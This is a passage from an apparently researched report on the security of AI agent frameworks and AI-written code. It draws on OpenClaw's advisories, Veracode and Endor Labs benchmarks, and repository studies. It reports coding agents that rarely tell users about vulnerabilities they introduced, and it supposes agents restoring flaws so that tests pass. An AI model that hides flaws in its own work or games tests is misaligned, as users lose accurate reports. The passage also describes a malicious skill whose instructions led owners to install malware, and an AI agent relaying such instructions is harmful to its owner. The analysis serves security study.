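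Suwansathit and colleagues argue that a single function for identifying senders, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13 display-name advisories, but this is true only if the function had been correct. The Telegram test shows that the developers wanted username matching, and a shared function that matched usernames would have put the flaw into every adapter. The more certain benefit is that the developers could then have repaired every adapter with a single fix.

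The larger parts of the framework had the same problem. A tool call could include the address of a gateway, and OpenClaw would connect to it and send its access token without checking whose gateway it was. Anyone who had the token and could run commands could also change the rules about which commands needed approval. Suwansathit and colleagues consider the assumption behind each design reasonable as long as everyone involved is honest. Together, the two flaws could let someone who influenced one tool call take control of the owner's machine. No part of the framework examined the whole path from the model's request to the command.

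OpenClaw's developers fixed these flaws in February, but similar ones kept appearing. On 26 September, vuln.today listed at least six flaws that let a permitted sender use functions meant only for the owner. One let the sender approve an action awaiting the owner's consent, and another let the sender export private records of the agent's work. Another entry from the same day describes two routes to the browser controls, only one of which required administrator rights. According to ClawBeat, the Trail of Bits audit found related problems in which permissions got lost between the steps of a request, or OpenClaw sometimes acted on something other than what it had checked.

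Many of the channel fixes only removed code. The developers deleted the name comparison from the Nextcloud Talk and Telegram adapters and the exception from the Twilio adapter. These adapters already had the correct check, and the flaw was extra code that bypassed it.

Other fixes were much larger. OpenClaw used to pass sandbox settings straight to Docker, the program that runs the sandbox, even if those settings would let the agent out. The fix added 691 lines and removed 6. Among other things, it added a denylist of folders on the owner's machine that the sandbox may not open. This list has the same weakness as the denylist that had failed to protect the gateway's settings.

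### Mistakes and design choices

The line-break flaw was an ordinary programming error that the developers could correct without taking anything away from users. The display-name flaw is less clear-cut, because the developers wanted the feature but had not considered who else could use it. Removing the feature made OpenClaw slightly less convenient. Steinberger acknowledges in the OpenClaw post that some security fixes removed features for ordinary users.

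OpenClaw's developers deliberately gave a skill's instructions the same authority as the owner's, even if a stranger had published the skill on ClawHub. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw did not check a signature to find out where a skill came from or whether anyone had altered it.

They describe a malicious skill called yahoofinance, which was presented as a source of financial data. Its instructions required the user to first install a helper program, which was malware. OpenClaw loaded the instructions as designed, and the agent could pass them on to an owner who trusted it. If the owner then installed the program by hand, OpenClaw's command policy did not apply. The skill did not rely on a programming error. Someone reported it as an ordinary GitHub issue, not as a security advisory, so a count of advisories can miss this kind of danger.

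OpenClaw is also designed for each agent to serve one trusted person. Steinberger says in the OpenClaw post that people who share an agent also share access to its tools, and that this is "the design, not a hidden auth bug". He makes this point against *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He objects that the researchers had disabled OpenClaw's guardrails. The OpenClaw project still publishes advisories when a non-owner bypasses a restriction it claims to enforce, as in the September cases.

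OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, included a new sandbox for untrusted code, but it was off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register.

A more careful programmer or a more capable coding agent might have parsed the line breaks correctly. But if the specification requires trusting every installed skill, even a perfect implementation will trust malicious ones.

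## How secure AI-written code is in set tasks

Premise 2 is that AI-written code has more flaws per line than human-written code. Researchers often start by giving many models the same programming task. They run one automatic check that the code works and another that it avoids a particular security flaw. They need the first check because code that does nothing would pass the second.

The failure rate doesn't show whether models do better or worse than human programmers unless both did the same tasks. If models get 44% of the tasks wrong, people might get 20% or 60% wrong.

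Older tests often checked only whether the code was secure. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, an early study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, among those that did not test whether the code worked.

### Veracode's short tasks

Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding flaws in code, has tested more than 100 models. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, five for each combination of four programming languages and four kinds of flaw. In each task, the model gets a comment describing what a function should do and has to complete the function. The function can be written safely or unsafely, and the instructions don't mention security. Veracode then checks the code with its own static analysis tool, which looks for known error patterns without running the code.

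Three of the four kinds of flaw let a user's text end up where it can do harm: in a database command (SQL injection), in the code of a web page (cross-site scripting) or in a program's log, where it can pass for a genuine entry (log injection). The fourth is weak cryptography, such as an outdated method of encryption.

The table shows how often models avoided each flaw. The July breakdown comes from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), and the October breakdown from *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026), a blog post about Veracode's latest update.

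| Kind of flaw | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Veracode's overall average | 55% | 56% | 62% |

The overall average depends heavily on which flaws Veracode chose. The July average would have been 85% if Veracode had tested only cryptography and SQL injection, and below 14% if it had tested only the other two. Every task also offers a chance to make a security mistake, unlike most code in a real project. The July result therefore doesn't mean that 44% of all AI-written code is insecure.

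Veracode explains the split by saying that safe database commands nearly always look the same, so a model can learn the pattern, while preventing log injection requires knowing where a piece of text came from and where it will go. This is plausible, but the tasks make it hard to test. A model given only one function cannot determine whether another part of the program has already cleaned the text. It could clean the text anyway, as a cautious programmer would, but if it doesn't, the function that the scanner flags might still be harmless in a real program.

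In Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), results varied much more by programming language than by type of model. Models built for programming averaged 51% in July and general-purpose models 52%. Models that reason before answering averaged 56%, against 51% for the rest. By language, the results were 63% for Python and 30% for Java. Veracode suspects that models learned from old Java code that predates modern protections.

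### How much the newest models improved

On 29 October, Veracode (2026) announced the first meaningful gain since 2025. The average score had risen to 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place with a record 73%. The announcement gave the previous high as 68%, scored by GPT-5.5 in July, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in autumn 2025. The record therefore rose by only one percentage point, which is less than one task in a set of 80.

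The rise in the average is also hard to interpret. Vonk points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so some of the gain may come from adding stronger models. The average across the four kinds of flaw rose only about one point, from 49% in July to 50% in October, while the headline figure rose by six.

In a test with the same number of tasks for each kind of flaw, that average should match the headline figure. It didn't match in spring or July either. The headline figure may cover only the latest models, while the breakdown includes older ones. If so, the newest models could be better at preventing log injection than the table shows. Vonk could not reconcile the October figures and notes that Veracode has not published the weighting.

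Veracode benefits commercially when AI-written code looks unsafe. It ends its July announcement by recommending its products, and it uses its own scanner to determine which answers count as insecure. Static analysis can flag safe code and miss unsafe code. Veracode also reports whether the code has valid syntax, but code with valid syntax may still not do what the comment describes.

For agent frameworks, Veracode's choice of which flaws to test is probably a bigger limitation than its commercial interest. Its tasks don't test for missing checks on who is making a request, a flaw that was common in OpenClaw.

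### Adding features to real projects

Zhao and colleagues' test is closer to how people build agent frameworks. They collected 186 cases in which programmers had fixed a vulnerability in an open-source Python project. For each, they took the version before the fix, deleted the whole feature that contained the flaw and asked a coding agent to write it again. The projects averaged 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solutions averaged 175 lines. The agents could read the project, run their code and revise it.

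The request described only the wanted behavior, but the agents also got a general reminder to consider security. Zhao and colleagues then ran each solution through the project's ordinary tests and the security tests that programmers had added with the original fix. They kept a task only if the old, vulnerable version passed the ordinary tests and failed the security tests, while the repaired version passed both. They also inspected the security tests by hand and rewrote any that required a particular implementation.

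The combination that most often wrote working code was SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, with the model Claude 4 Sonnet. It solved 57% of the tasks, but only 11.8% of its solutions both worked and passed the security tests, so 79% of its working solutions were insecure. Across all twelve combinations of agent and model, an average of about 8% of solutions were working and secure. Telling the best combination exactly which kind of flaw to avoid raised its share of working, secure solutions only to 15.1%.

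Unlike the models Veracode tested, these agents were reminded about security and had access to the rest of the project, yet they still usually left the flaw in. Veracode's results therefore can't be explained only by its scanner or its use of isolated functions.

Models that solved more tasks did not always write more secure code. Gemini 3 Pro solved about twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro when both used SWE-agent. But on tasks that all four models solved, 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 30% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. That comparison covers few tasks, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 of the 186 with any one agent.

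SecureAgentBench, another test from 2025, also turns past vulnerability fixes into tasks for coding agents. According to Zhao and colleagues, its solutions are shorter than in their own test, averaging 42.5 lines, and it covers 11 weakness classes compared with their 79.

### One task, from request to test

One task comes from Django, a Python toolkit for building websites. The agent had to write verify_password, a function that compares a typed password with a scrambled version in the database. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a function that worked correctly.

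Django deliberately makes password checking slow to hinder guessing. It takes just as long to refuse a username that doesn't exist, so the delay shouldn't reveal which usernames are real. However, some real accounts have no usable password. The agent's function refused logins to these accounts immediately, so a stranger could tell from the quick refusal that an account existed.

When there is no usable password, the function should still do the slow calculation and discard the result. This step looks pointless, and ordinary tests can't detect that it is missing, because the function refuses the login either way.

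The programmers who fixed Django added a test named test_make_password_calls. Judging by its name, it checks whether the function calls the slow calculation, which would be more reliable than timing the response. A programmer would have to know about the problem to write such a test.

### Results for 2026 models

Endor Labs, which sells security software for coding agents, runs a version of Zhao and colleagues' test on new models. It tells the agents to follow security best practices but doesn't mention that each task has a known flaw. It leaves a few tasks out of the scores because their security tests require details that nobody could reasonably guess.

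The first four rows below come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026), with tests from February to May. The last three come from Compagna's *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026), an Endor Labs post from September. The final column is the difference between the two columns before it.

| Coding agent and model | Worked | Worked and secure | Worked but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
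| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 67.6% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 40.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% |

On this test, the share of Claude Code solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 6.1% with Sonnet 4 to 37.4% with Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September.

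But someone who accepts any code that works would get more insecure features from Fable 5.1 than from Sonnet 4, about 50 per 100 requests compared with 39. Sonnet 4 failed more often, and its user would have noticed many of those failures because the feature didn't work. An agent that improves faster at writing working code than at writing secure code can therefore be more dangerous for people who don't read the code.

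In an independent comparison with similar results, Ilya Kabanov tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and two Gemini models (3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro) on 200 tasks from two established tests. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* that 83% to 95% of the solutions worked, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation of models. Only 24% to 36% both worked and avoided the flaw the task tested for. Checkmarx, another security company, paid for the study but said it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

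Because the fixes are public, a model may have seen them in training. Endor Labs doesn't count a solution if it finds that the agent remembered the fix or looked it up. This changes the ranking, because Opus 5 would lead Fable 5.1 on security by 46.4% to 41.3% if remembered fixes counted. The adjustment depends partly on a language model's judgment of whether each suspicious solution was remembered.

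One of the tasks that only Fable 5.1 solved securely involved a flaw similar to those in OpenClaw. The task concerned a feature of Home Assistant, a program for controlling household devices, that shows the program's error log over the network. The original programmers had used a built-in file-serving method that skipped the login check, so anyone on the network could read the log. Fable 5.1 read the login code before changing anything, noticed that "static paths bypass the view auth check", and made the log require a login.

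Fable 5.1 also rebuilt a tool that removes dangerous code from web pages. The original had a cross-site scripting flaw. It cleaned the text before converting unusual characters into ordinary ones, and the conversion could turn harmless text back into working code. Fable 5.1 prevented this by converting the characters first. Models prevented this kind of flaw in only 18% of Veracode's October tasks, but an agent that can study the whole program can prevent at least some such flaws.

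These successes are weak evidence about the code OpenClaw already had by January, which older models wrote. Endor Labs' earliest result for Codex, Steinberger's main tool, is from March, when 63.1% of its solutions with GPT-5.4 worked and 21.8% were also secure.

### What the human score would be

Zhao and colleagues selected tasks in which a human had written code that worked but contained a vulnerability. That human code would score 0% on security, so even the weakest agent did better. This doesn't show that AI writes safer code than people. If someone chose only tasks that an AI had got wrong, the AI would score 0% and human programmers would probably score much higher.

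The selection also makes the tasks unusually difficult, because at least one programmer missed each flaw and some, like Django's timing difference, are easy to overlook. Agents might do better on ordinary login code. However, the security tests, an average of 3.5 per task, mainly check for one known flaw, so a solution that passes them could still contain a different vulnerability.

Premise 2 depends on the number of flaws per line, which none of these rates measures. If one feature in twenty had a security trap like those in the test, and an agent fell into half of them, one feature in forty would have such a flaw. Whether that is worse than human work would depend on how often people fall into the same traps. Measuring that would require programmers to write the same features without knowing where the flaws had been.

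## Whether AI-written code has more flaws than human code in real projects

In many real projects, people and coding agents change the same program, so researchers can compare their code directly. They usually compare vulnerability density, the number of vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. A program of 50,000 lines with 20 known vulnerabilities has a density of 0.4.

Vulnerability density also varies with the size of the application. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) studied 200 web applications written almost entirely by AI. Those of up to 5,000 lines had 0.85 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, and those above 20,000 lines had 0.22. Comparing small AI-written applications with large human-written ones could therefore show a fourfold difference that had nothing to do with AI. A program's age, its programming language and the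 number of people looking for flaws can also distort comparisons. The fairest comparison takes AI and human changes from the same projects and the same period, and checks both with the same tool.

### Recorded coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from just over 700 public repositories. It had unusually good records of who wrote the code, because the developers had all installed Entire, a tool that logs each session and records which committed lines came from the agent. The study therefore did not depend on co-author lines in commit messages.

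For every commit, they ran the static analysis tool Semgrep on the code before and after the change, then counted the security findings that appeared or disappeared in the changed files. The last column of the table applies their rates to a framework built from 500,000 added lines.

| Who wrote the committed lines | Share of sessions | New findings per 1,000 added lines | Findings fixed per 1,000 added lines | New findings in 500,000 added lines |
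|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent wrote more than 99% ("vibe coding") | 41.1% | 0.47 | 0.08 | 235 |
| Agent and human ("collaborative") | 33.9% | 0.15 | 0.08 | 75 |
| Human only | 25.0% | 0.12 | 0.04 | 60 |

The label "vibe coding" here depends on who wrote the code, regardless of whether anyone read it. Users in these sessions objected to the agent's work about as often as users in the other groups, so many of them were paying some attention.

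A Semgrep finding shows that code matches a risky pattern, but doesn't establish that an outsider could exploit it. For example, 13% of the new findings concerned JavaScript that joins file paths without cleaning them, which is harmless if no outsider can influence the path. Another 33% concerned build scripts that refer to a third party's component by a label that its owner could later point to different code. This puts the project's build process at risk, but it doesn't let a stranger give orders to a running agent.

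Semgrep can also miss serious flaws. OpenClaw's display-name check was an ordinary text comparison, which looks safe unless the reader knows that users can change their names. The framework with 235 findings could therefore have more than 235 vulnerabilities or far fewer.

The human rate may also be low for reasons unrelated to careful programming. The rate across all three groups was 0.13, barely above the human-only rate. If that is a simple pooled average, the vibe-coded commits contained only about 3% of the added lines (at most 6%, allowing for rounding), despite making up 41% of sessions. The other commits must then have been far larger. Some may have added copied libraries or automatically generated files, which could lower the human rate because they would count as human lines if the logged agent didn't write them.

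Baumann and colleagues also did not adjust these rates for differences between projects. A developer might let an agent write a whole new website but edit a mature library by hand. The sample consists of early adopters of one logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions come from that tool's own repository.

### Agent and human changes in the same repositories

Xia and Miller (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, studying 182 repositories with regular contributions from both agents and people, covering May 2025 to May 2026. They also ran Semgrep before and after each commit, but their statistical model allowed for some repositories having more findings than others, whoever writes the code.

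Agents' commits introduced 1.14 times as many security findings per line of source code as human commits (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.21). For findings in Semgrep's most severe category, the ratio was 1.51 (1.33 to 1.70). Agents also added 1.10 times as many packages with known vulnerabilities as humans did, per line of the files that list a project's third-party packages.

These differences are much smaller than the nearly fourfold one in SWE-chat. If the 500,000-line framework would have had 60 findings when written by human programmers, a ratio of 1.14 gives about 68 when written by agents, while the SWE-chat ratio gives about 235.

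Xia and Miller probably understate the difference, because they identified agents by names and signatures in the commits and so counted any unsigned AI code as human. But this can't explain much of the gap between the two studies. Even if AI had written half of the lines counted as human, with the same flaw rate as the signed AI code, the true ratio would be only about 1.33.

They also tracked whether a later commit changed or removed each added line, and why. Bug fixes changed agents' lines at a 51% higher rate than human lines. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. For security fixes, the estimated difference was 20%, but it was uncertain enough that there might be no difference.

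### Pull requests from five agents

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found possible security flaws less often in AI agents' pull requests than in human ones. The study searched the lines added in 8,933 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 for text patterns associated with eight weakness classes. At least one pattern appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. Agents were less likely to write a password or secret key into the code (0.9% against 2.2%), and no weakness class was reliably more common in their work.

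Claude Code was an exception, with a match in 9.5% of its pull requests. But Kraishan analyzed only 241 Claude Code pull requests, and they were unusually large. The median one changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for human pull requests, so each had many more chances to contain a match. Per line, all five agents were close to the human rate, with Claude Code slightly above it and three others slightly below. The results are therefore better evidence that agents and people had similar rates than that agents wrote safer code.

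The projects were not fully matched either. The human pull requests came from 810 repositories, and about 70% of the agents' pull requests in the dataset came from other repositories.

The choice of tool can change the results considerably. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) used Semgrep to check 675 security-related pull requests from the same collection of 33,596 agent pull requests. Semgrep found new problems in 15.4% of them, more than five times Kraishan's 2.9%, and 853 problems in total.

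Security work may offer more chances to make a security mistake. But 36% of these findings concerned inefficient regular expressions, a class not among Kraishan's eight. Such expressions are text-matching rules that can become very slow on a carefully chosen input. The next most common were command injection (13%) and path traversal (10%), in which an outsider's text ends up in a command or a file path. Rabbi and colleagues had no human pull requests for comparison, so it is unclear from their 15.4% whether people would have done better.

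Agents also repair and strengthen code. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 security-related pull requests in the same collection, using a different filter. Most of this work was supportive, such as adding tests, documentation and better error handling. A count of newly introduced flaws does not include these improvements.

A net count of vulnerabilities can miss new ones. According to *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), 98.53% of AI agents' "silent" pull requests, which drew no discussion, left the number of vulnerabilities in a project unchanged. But a pull request that fixed one vulnerability and introduced another would count as unchanged. Many pull requests are also so small that they would probably contain no vulnerability, whoever wrote them.

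### The commit before each bug fix

The largest study with a result in AI's favor is the repository census by Khosravani and Mockus, who identified AI commits by the traces they leave. For each bug fix by a human, they checked whether AI had made the previous commit to the same file. They then compared AI's share of these earlier commits with its share of all commits in the project.

Suppose AI made 30% of a project's commits. If AI and human commits were equally likely to come just before a human bug fix, AI commits should precede about 30% of those fixes. The ratio of the actual share to this expected share was 0.33 for Claude Code, so its commits would precede only about 10% of the fixes in this example. The ratio was 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. The data included more than 60 million bug fixes.

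Khosravani and Mockus think the main reason is that developers gave AI different work. In the same projects, 55.4% of Claude Code's commit messages mentioned fixing a bug, compared with 41.8% of human ones. A small repair may be less likely than a complicated new feature to need a later fix. If so, the ratios don't show that AI would have written the humans' code with fewer bugs.

The method could also give a low ratio even if AI and human code were equally buggy. Xia and Miller found that agents tend to work on agent-written code, and that agents made nearly half of the bug-fix changes to agents' lines. The census counted only fixes by humans. If people mostly repair human files and agents mostly repair their own, human fixes will usually follow human commits.

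Khosravani and Mockus checked their shortcut against a stricter method that traces the individual lines a fix changed. The two agreed in 99% of 357 cases, but this is weak evidence that the shortcut works. The stricter method traced only 1.1% of the cases to AI, so labeling every case "human" would have produced about the same agreement.

The census is also missing between 15% and 46% of commits from the period after developers adopted AI, so the previous commit in the data is often not the real one. Khosravani and Mockus consider this evidence the weakest they have on code quality. Their data on how often developers undo a commit are mixed. Developers undid 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones, but in OpenHands's projects they undid 1.38% of its commits and 1.03% of human ones.

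### Applications that AI wrote almost entirely

Deng and colleagues looked for exploitable vulnerabilities, not just suspicious patterns. They began with 74,800 GitHub repositories containing traces of Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions. They excluded very small, very large and poorly documented projects, then kept only those in which AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of all commits, and had written at least 90% of the lines. This left 9,041 applications, 96% of them web applications. The researchers chose their 200 applications at random from the 984 web applications that were online.

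The researchers had two AI coding agents audit each application, each with two sets of security instructions. The audits produced 11,150 reports. After merging duplicates and excluding flaws that AI had not introduced, the researchers had 2,125 candidates. Another agent tried to confirm each candidate with a harmless test. Two of the researchers then inspected the code and the live website, and accepted only vulnerabilities that both considered exploitable, 1,186 in total.

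The researchers found at least one vulnerability in 182 of the 200 applications (91%) and rated 66% of the vulnerabilities high or critical. The most common kind was broken access control, which lets people see or do things without permission. It accounted for 29% of the vulnerabilities and affected 64% of the applications. OpenClaw's advisories describe many flaws of this general kind.

Deng and colleagues also traced how each vulnerability arose. The four most common causes were:

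| Cause | Share of vulnerabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The code broke a security rule that the user had not mentioned | 55.5% | Putting outside text into a web page without making it safe |
| The AI designed the application for a demonstration | 14.7% | Storing access tokens in the browser with only a reversible encoding |
| The AI added a protection in one place but not others | 9.3% | A new key check that left 11 older functions open |
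| A repair weakened a protection | 8.4% | A way around the login, added because the login had an error |

These causes might be just as common in code by inexperienced or hurried people. The study didn't include human-written applications for comparison, so the 91% figure shows how common vulnerabilities are in this kind of software, not how much AI contributes to them. The nearest reference figures come from OWASP, which publishes a standard list of web security risks and reports broken access control in 3.74% of applications, far below the study's 64%. Deng and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly because OWASP covers different applications and uses different methods. Four AI audits of each application would probably find many flaws that a routine scan misses.

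They also repeated the original tasks for 70 of the vulnerabilities with newer models. With GPT-5.6-Terra and a short, non-expert request, the same or a similar vulnerability reappeared in 26% of runs. Asking for production-ready code reduced this to 11%, but a more detailed technical request raised it to 46%, because the agents followed the detailed instructions more literally and used less of their own judgment about security. The flaw rate of AI-written code therefore depends on how the request is written, even for one model and one task.

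### AI code in popular projects

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, built a detector that tries to recognize AI code from the code itself. They applied it to commits made between 2022 and 2025 in GitHub's 1,000 most popular repositories, and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVEs.

The researchers found AI code mostly in tests, documentation, refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) and glue code, which connects other parts of a program. People wrote most of the core logic and the security-critical settings. If the AI code in these projects has few vulnerabilities, that might be because it was easier to write. But in agent frameworks, glue code such as OpenClaw's channel adapters is often security-critical.

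Some classes of weakness were over-represented in the code the detector labeled as AI. This doesn't prove that AI code has more flaws in total, since other classes could be rarer. Nearly identical insecure passages also appeared in unrelated projects, which Wang and colleagues attribute to developers using the same models. When people reviewed AI changes superficially, the defects lasted longer, stayed exposed to the network and spread to more files and repositories.

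These results depend on how reliably the detector tells AI code from human code. Wang and colleagues used files from 2008 to 2010 as their human samples to be sure that people had written them. Their AI samples came from 11 modern models doing 165 set tasks, so a detector could do well partly by telling old code from new. Web and application development also made up 56% of the AI samples but only 26% of the human ones. The detector might therefore mistake a person's modern web code for AI code. Web code has its own typical weaknesses, so this mistake alone could make some classes of weakness look more common in AI code than they are.

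### Why the results differ

The studies measured AI doing different jobs. An agent that changes a few lines in an established project can often rely on a login system that people have already built and tested, but one that writes a whole application also has to decide who can log in and where to check permissions. The results from established projects may therefore understate the flaws in a framework like OpenClaw, where agents wrote most of the code from the beginning.

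Human involvement probably matters too. In SWE-chat, commits that people and agents wrote together had almost as few new findings per line as human-only commits. Xia and Miller found that agents' lines needed more rework relative to human lines in projects that merged more pull requests without review, with an increase of about 6% for each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed pull requests. These are only associations, and a careless team might both skip reviews and give its agents poor instructions.

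Even a recorded review may not involve a person. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares reviews of agent and human pull requests in the same repositories. Among the reviewed pull requests, people took part in reviewing 42% of the agents' and 47% of the humans'. Only 8% of the agents' reviewed pull requests were reviewed by people alone, compared with 25% of the humans'. Some people may also have read the code without commenting.

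Bug fixes are also a poor guide to vulnerabilities, because an owner may never notice a flaw that doesn't break the features they want. The census's bug-fix ratios would therefore be weak evidence about premise 2 even if its data were complete.

Premise 2 has some support, but the difference is probably modest for ordinary changes to established projects. In the best comparison, AI-written code had a rate of security findings 14% above that of human code, and 51% above for the most severe findings. Kraishan found almost no difference per line of code. The much larger difference in SWE-chat may be closer to what happens when agents write everything, but that study can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the project.

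None of these comparisons looks specifically at agent frameworks, and the tools they used are poor at detecting missing permission checks, the flaws that matter most in those frameworks. Deng and colleagues found many such flaws but made no comparison with human-written code.

If the modest estimate is right, the amount of code matters far more than its quality. In Willison's example, a programmer goes from producing 200 lines a day to 2,000. That would mean ten times as many findings a day even if the AI's code were as good as the programmer's own. A ratio of 1.14 would raise that only to 11.4 times.

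## How flaws get into fast AI-assisted projects and stay there

Premise 3 is that checking does not keep pace with the code. If a project starts writing ten times as much code, its tests, reviewers and release checks must catch a much larger share of flaws to avoid releasing more of them. This is hard when people have less time to read each change. Coding agents can also copy the flaws that get through, because they use a project's existing code as a model for new code.

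### Copying existing flaws

A coding agent usually looks for similar code in a project before writing its own, so that the new code fits in. To test what happens when the existing code is insecure, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues gave agents identical tasks in versions of a project that differed only in how secure that code was (*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, 2026).

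In one experiment, an agent had to write the server side of a web application in a folder that already held up to five others. The new application did not depend on the others, and the request did not mention them. The researchers then tested whether each new application worked and resisted a set of standard attacks. Across 96 tasks and three agents, insecure applications in the folder lowered the share of new ones that passed both tests by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with having no other applications there, while secure applications raised it by 4.4 points.

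The effect was much larger in real C and C++ projects. Sun and colleagues chose 20 places where programmers had fixed a memory-safety vulnerability, deleted the code there and asked agents to rewrite it. GPT-5.6 Sol's code was secure 91% of the time when similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary check, and 42% of the time when it didn't. The average gap for five agents was 35.4 percentage points.

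The size of the gap depended on the request:

| Instruction added to the request | Gap between secure and insecure surroundings |
|---|---|
| None | 25 to 49 points |
| Follow the project's structure and code style | 39 to 55 points |
| Don't bring in bugs from existing code, or follow security best practices | 11 to 32 points |

Even with security warnings, a gap remained for every agent. In the web experiment, telling agents to be careful with existing code also reduced the benefit of secure neighboring code. The warning seems to have made agents copy less code of any kind, without helping them identify the insecure parts.

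The agents mostly copied specific mistakes. When the neighbors had only types of flaws that did not apply to the new application, the effect was small and inconsistent.

When Sun and colleagues asked three of the agents to review vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 64% to 76% of cases. But they rarely mentioned it without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of vulnerable cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, and the other three agents never did. A developer who reads only the agent's closing message will therefore rarely learn about the flaw.

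In *SoK* (December 2025), Wu, Li and colleagues found almost no copying of vulnerabilities from example code. They showed six models either the vulnerable or the repaired version of 200 short functions and had them write new code. Seeing the vulnerable version increased vulnerable results by only 1.0% to 5.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This held even when the request told the model to imitate the example closely.

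Both results can be right, because the models were in different situations. Wu and colleagues gave each model one function of at most 2,000 characters and no project to explore. In the C and C++ tasks, the agents found their own examples and needed the surrounding code to work out how to write the missing part. In the web experiment, where the agents didn't need the existing code, insecure code nearby made a difference of only a few points.

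An effect that small would probably not have shown up in the earlier study. With 200 functions in each group and about 45% of results vulnerable, the groups would have to differ by roughly ten percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Copying may therefore be a serious problem mainly when an agent relies on existing code, as it would when adding a channel adapter to a framework that already has fifteen.

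The 35-point gap does not apply to all programming, because Sun and colleagues took their tasks only from vulnerabilities that had sufficiently similar code elsewhere in the project. These were 253 of the 804 vulnerabilities the team considered at that stage. The team also studied only one step at a time, so they did not measure whether copied flaws build up as later agents copy them again.

For a rough estimate of that build-up, suppose an agent writes 14 similar functions, one after another. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, about 1 of the 14 would fail the security test if every existing example were secure, and about 8 would fail if every example were insecure. Most real projects would fall in between because they contain a mix of secure and insecure examples.

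### Solving the same problem again

A person who has worked on a project for a year probably remembers that it has a function for checking permissions. A coding agent has only the project's instruction files and whatever it reads during that session. If it doesn't find the function, it may write its own check, and the two checks can give different results.

*A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents find the code they need for security. In each of its 145 tasks, built from real vulnerabilities in 51 projects, the agent had to rewrite a deleted piece of code. Experts had marked the existing code that enforced or defined the relevant security rule. The agents could read and run the whole project, but they saw this marked code in only 27% to 36% of runs. About 71% of their searches were for functional things, such as a file format, and only 9% were for security concepts.

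| What happened in the run | Share of runs with working, secure code |
|---|---|
| The agent saw the safeguard and used it | 34.5% |
| The agent saw the safeguard but didn't use it | 15.8% |
| The agent never saw the safeguard | 12.7% |

These figures don't prove that seeing the safeguard helped, since agents may find it more often on easier tasks. But Yu and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they controlled what six models saw. When the models saw only the file they had to complete, 12.6% of the results worked and were secure. Adding the safeguards and the code that outside data passes through raised this to 24.8%.

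They also used this method to test whether the model copies insecure code. Adding one insecure example raised the share of working but exploitable code by 6.3 percentage points, even though the safeguard was still visible to the model. Adding irrelevant code of the same length raised it by only 0.6 points.

One task came from OpenEMR, a program for managing medical records. In the vulnerable version, any logged-in user could change a patient's record. The code showing which permission this should require was in a different file, for the page that displays the patient's details. Models that saw only the file they were completing wrote no secure version in 18 attempts.

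Given general security advice, the models wrote one secure version out of 18. The code usually either checked only that the user had logged in or required administrator rights, which locked out the clinicians who needed access. Given the actual rule, the models wrote 12 secure versions. Four of the others checked the permission only after carrying out the request.

The rule was specific to OpenEMR, so the answer could not be worked out from general knowledge of security. Agent frameworks also have many project-specific rules, such as which senders may give the agent orders. OpenClaw's separate sender checks are consistent with this, but people in a hurry also write the same check twice.

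### Tests that match the code

A coding agent that writes a test for existing code may write it to expect whatever the code already does, including any flaw. OpenClaw's Telegram test, for example, expected flawed behavior. If someone later fixes such a flaw, the test fails, and an agent told to make every test pass might put the flaw back.

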